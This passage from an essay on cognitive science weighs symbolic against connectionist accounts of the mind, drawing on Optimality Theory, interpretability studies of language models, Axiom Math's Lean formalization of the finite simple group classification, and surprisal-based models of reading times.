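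On this theory, German and English have the same constraints and differ only in how they rank them. German ranks the first constraint higher, so "rat" wins, while English ranks the second higher, so "bad" keeps its "d".

The theory predicts that every ranking of the constraints is a possible language and that no other language is possible. Five constraints have 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 rankings. With only the two constraints above, no ranking makes speakers turn a final "t" into a "d", because that would break both constraints for no benefit. Linguists have argued over whether Lezgian, a language of the Caucasus, does something like this.

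The idea of a best compromise came from Smolensky's work on networks, which settle into the state that best satisfies their weighted connections. In an earlier version of the theory, he and his colleagues gave each constraint a numerical weight. Suppose the weights are 10 and 1. One pronunciation breaks the heavier constraint once, for a penalty of 10, and another breaks the lighter one twelve times, for a penalty of 12. The first wins under the weighted grammar because its penalty is lower. Under Optimality Theory the second wins, because constraints are strictly ranked and no number of lesser violations can outweigh a greater one. This strict ranking is closer to the hard rules of traditional linguistics.

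Optimality Theory is the clearest example of what Pinker and Prince called revisionist symbol processing. It keeps symbols such as consonants and syllables but replaces the operations on them with a method that came from networks. It has not replaced ordered rules everywhere, because some sound patterns depend on an intermediate form that no one pronounces. Ordered rules explain these patterns easily, but the original version of Optimality Theory does not, because it has no intermediate steps.

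### Whether language models settle the argument

Keller and Eisenmann describe large language models as the current peak of the connectionist approach. These models store information in weights and have no built-in rules of grammar or logic, yet they write fluent prose, program computers and prove theorems. If these abilities are enough to settle a dispute about how people think, they settle it in favor of the connectionists.

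The most careful argument in this direction is *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025). People combine ideas freely, produce sentences they have never heard, and learn from few examples, and psychologists used to infer from this that the mind manipulates symbols. Networks now do all three to a considerable extent. About 67 per cent of the sentences that GPT-2, a 2019 model, produced had a grammatical structure found in none of its training sentences. With meta-learning, the kind of training that Lake and Baroni used, networks can also learn a new category or language from few examples. These behaviours are therefore no longer good evidence that a system works by explicit symbolic rules.

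Griffiths and colleagues propose, in Marr's terms, that symbolic systems describe the problem a mind has to solve, and networks describe the procedure by which it reaches an approximate solution. For example, the argument "All flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers" is invalid, though its conclusion is true. People tend to accept such arguments because they believe the conclusion, and language models make the same kind of mistake. Logic specifies the correct answer, and a process that mixes logic with general knowledge explains why people and models get it wrong.

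The proposal is attractive, but it gives symbolic theories a smaller role than many of their supporters want. Newell, Simon and Fodor claimed that people solve problems by manipulating symbols, which is a claim about procedure. Griffiths and colleagues don't say this claim is false, but they say its supporters need new evidence, either from behaviour that networks cannot match or from inside the networks.

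Language models also can't settle the matter, for two reasons. First, they train on computer code, mathematics and human writing, all of which have symbolic structure, so they may only be reproducing structure that human minds put there by other means. Second, they learn from trillions of words, whereas Griffiths and colleagues estimate that a human learner encounters between 10 million and 100 million. A model trained on 10 trillion words gets at least 100,000 times as many as a person, and models trained on a human amount of text have a much less impressive command of language. Language models prove that a network can acquire these abilities, but children may acquire them differently.

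### Symbolic structure inside trained networks

A network built without symbols may still develop them. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), McCoy, Soulos, Smolensky and colleagues looked inside trained networks for the tensor products that Smolensky had designed by hand.

McCoy and colleagues began with small networks that reverse lists, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. The first half of such a network converts the list into a row of numbers, and the second half uses those numbers to write the answer. Ten networks learned to do this perfectly on lists they had not seen. The researchers then built a substitute for the first half. It could produce numbers only by combining a code for each letter with a code for the letter's position, adding up the results and applying one fixed transformation to the total. They trained the substitute to imitate the original numbers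 and connected it to the original second half. The second half's answers hardly changed, though it should have failed if the network's numbers had been organized in some quite different way.

The same method worked on three classes of small network and on seven language models. On one of these, GPT-OSS, it worked for arithmetic, logic, computer code and language. McCoy and colleagues could also edit the structure and predict the result. In "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they moved "clever" from the doctor's position to the lawyer's inside the model, and the model behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

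A network could pass some of these tests with a separate code for every pair of word and position, and no general rule for combining them. To check this, McCoy and colleagues trained the substitute on sentences in which "scientist" never appeared as the subject, then tested it on sentences in which the word did. The substitute still worked. There would be no reason to expect this if each pair had its own unrelated code, so the model must combine "scientist" with the role of subject in much the same way as it combines other words.

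Keller and Eisenmann describe a different kind of evidence, which comes from inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it first activates a representation of Texas and then one of Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the representation of Texas with one of California, the answer changed to Sacramento. Pinker and Prince had said that if networks eliminate symbols, researchers should find no states that match the intermediate steps of a symbolic account, but the representation of Texas matches such a step. Keller and Eisenmann point out that the evidence is incomplete, because the method explains the model's answers to only some prompts and researchers have to label many of the patterns by hand.

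These results count against the view that networks make symbols unnecessary, at least for these tasks. They also make Newell and Simon's hypothesis harder to refute, because a language model may contain symbols and so may not be a counterexample. Anyone who defends the hypothesis this way has to accept that a symbol can be a pattern spread over thousands of units, which no programmer put there and which fits the definition only approximately.

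They also give Antony and Levine an answer. A symbolic description of a network can be approximately true in the sense that replacing the real structure with the described one changes little, and altering the described structure has the effects researchers expect. Antony and Levine would probably reply that such a network implements symbols. To decide between this and Smolensky's view, researchers could study the network activity that the symbolic description leaves out. If that activity is only noise, the network is an implementation, but if it predicts which mistakes the network makes and when, Smolensky was right that the full explanation lies below the level of symbols.

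None of this work examined people. McCoy and colleagues also had to propose the roles themselves, and other proposals might fit as well. But the dispute of the 1980s was partly about what networks could contain, and researchers can now test that experimentally.

### AI agents and a proof checker

In 1988 Smolensky imagined a system that would prove theorems by combining intuition and rules. The intuitive part would suggest goals and steps, and the rule-following part would check them. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math finished a project that used much the same method on what may be the longest proof people have ever written.

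The proof concerns finite groups, collections of transformations such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Doing two of these rotations in a row has the same effect as one of the 24, and each can be undone. All finite groups are built from simple groups, as molecules are built from atoms, and the theorem classifies the simple groups. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the original proof covers about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. In 24 days, dozens of AI agents directed by the company's staff produced a version of 43.1 million lines in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

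In this system, the agents use neural networks to read the old articles, decide what to prove next and write the steps. Lean's kernel, the small program at its centre, only checks those steps. It accepts a step only if fixed rules about the form of the expressions allow it, much as P is derived from "P and Q" in Fodor and Pylyshyn's example.

A proof this long needs such a checker. The proof contains about 2.05 million definitions, theorems and other declarations. If the agents got 99.99 per cent of them right and nobody checked, about 205 would be wrong, and one could be enough to ruin the proof. An agent can make many mistakes along the way because the kernel keeps faulty steps out of the finished version. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues also report a problem in a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which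 is one part of the classification. They proved the theorem a different way.

The kernel can't check whether a definition captures what mathematicians mean by a word such as "group", so people still have to read the definitions and the final statement. Smolensky's proposal also differed in that he wanted a single network to do both jobs, with its rule-following built from the same units as its intuition, whereas Lean is a separate program.

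The two approaches don't have to compete when the aim is building systems. The case is weaker evidence about how people think. If mathematicians' minds contained anything like Lean's kernel, a flawed argument should not have got past its author, the referees and later readers. The fact that one did fits Smolensky's view that people follow rules by a process that is not itself strict, though even a strict reasoner can go wrong by skipping a step that looks obvious.

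### Building and explaining

In *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language*, Popescu-Belis (2026) asks whether someone who can build a chatbot understands human language, as someone who can build a clock understands how to measure time. He concludes that the technology has not substantially deepened our understanding of language. The history of language technology supports his conclusion. Early designers of translation programs tried to copy the stages that linguists had described, from word endings through grammar to meaning. Programs that counted sequences of words later did better, and networks did better still. In the 1980s the head of one team reportedly said that its results improved whenever he fired a linguist.

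His other argument is that language models are too unlike people. Children learn by talking with others and hear at most a few thousand words a day, while models learn mostly by completing text. Training a large model takes gigawatt-hours of electricity, while a brain uses less than a kilowatt-hour a day. He finds nothing in a transformer that closely resembles the brain, apart from simple units and weighted connections.

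Of these differences, the way children learn matters much more than the amount of energy used, which concerns the material and tells us little about the procedure. A theory of language has to explain how children learn from so little language. An engineer, however, can improve a chatbot with more text and larger networks without asking how children learn.

But Popescu-Belis's conclusion is somewhat too strong. Language models have shown that a learner can learn a great deal of grammar from text without starting with rules of grammar, which many linguists had doubted. Researchers can also change one part of a model at a time, as McCoy and colleagues did, which nobody can do to a person.

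Language models also help predict how long people take to read a word. Psychologists measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, −log₂ P, where P is the probability of the word given what came before. A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. People take longer to read words with higher surprisal, and a language model can supply the probabilities for any text.

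In 2023 Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler found that, in several families of language models, surprisal values fitted people's reading times less well as the models got larger and better at predicting the next word, although better models might be expected to fit them better. The larger models' estimates of reading times were especially poor for words such as names, which the models predicted more easily than readers apparently did. Oh and Schuler suggest that these models have memorized much more text than any reader could.
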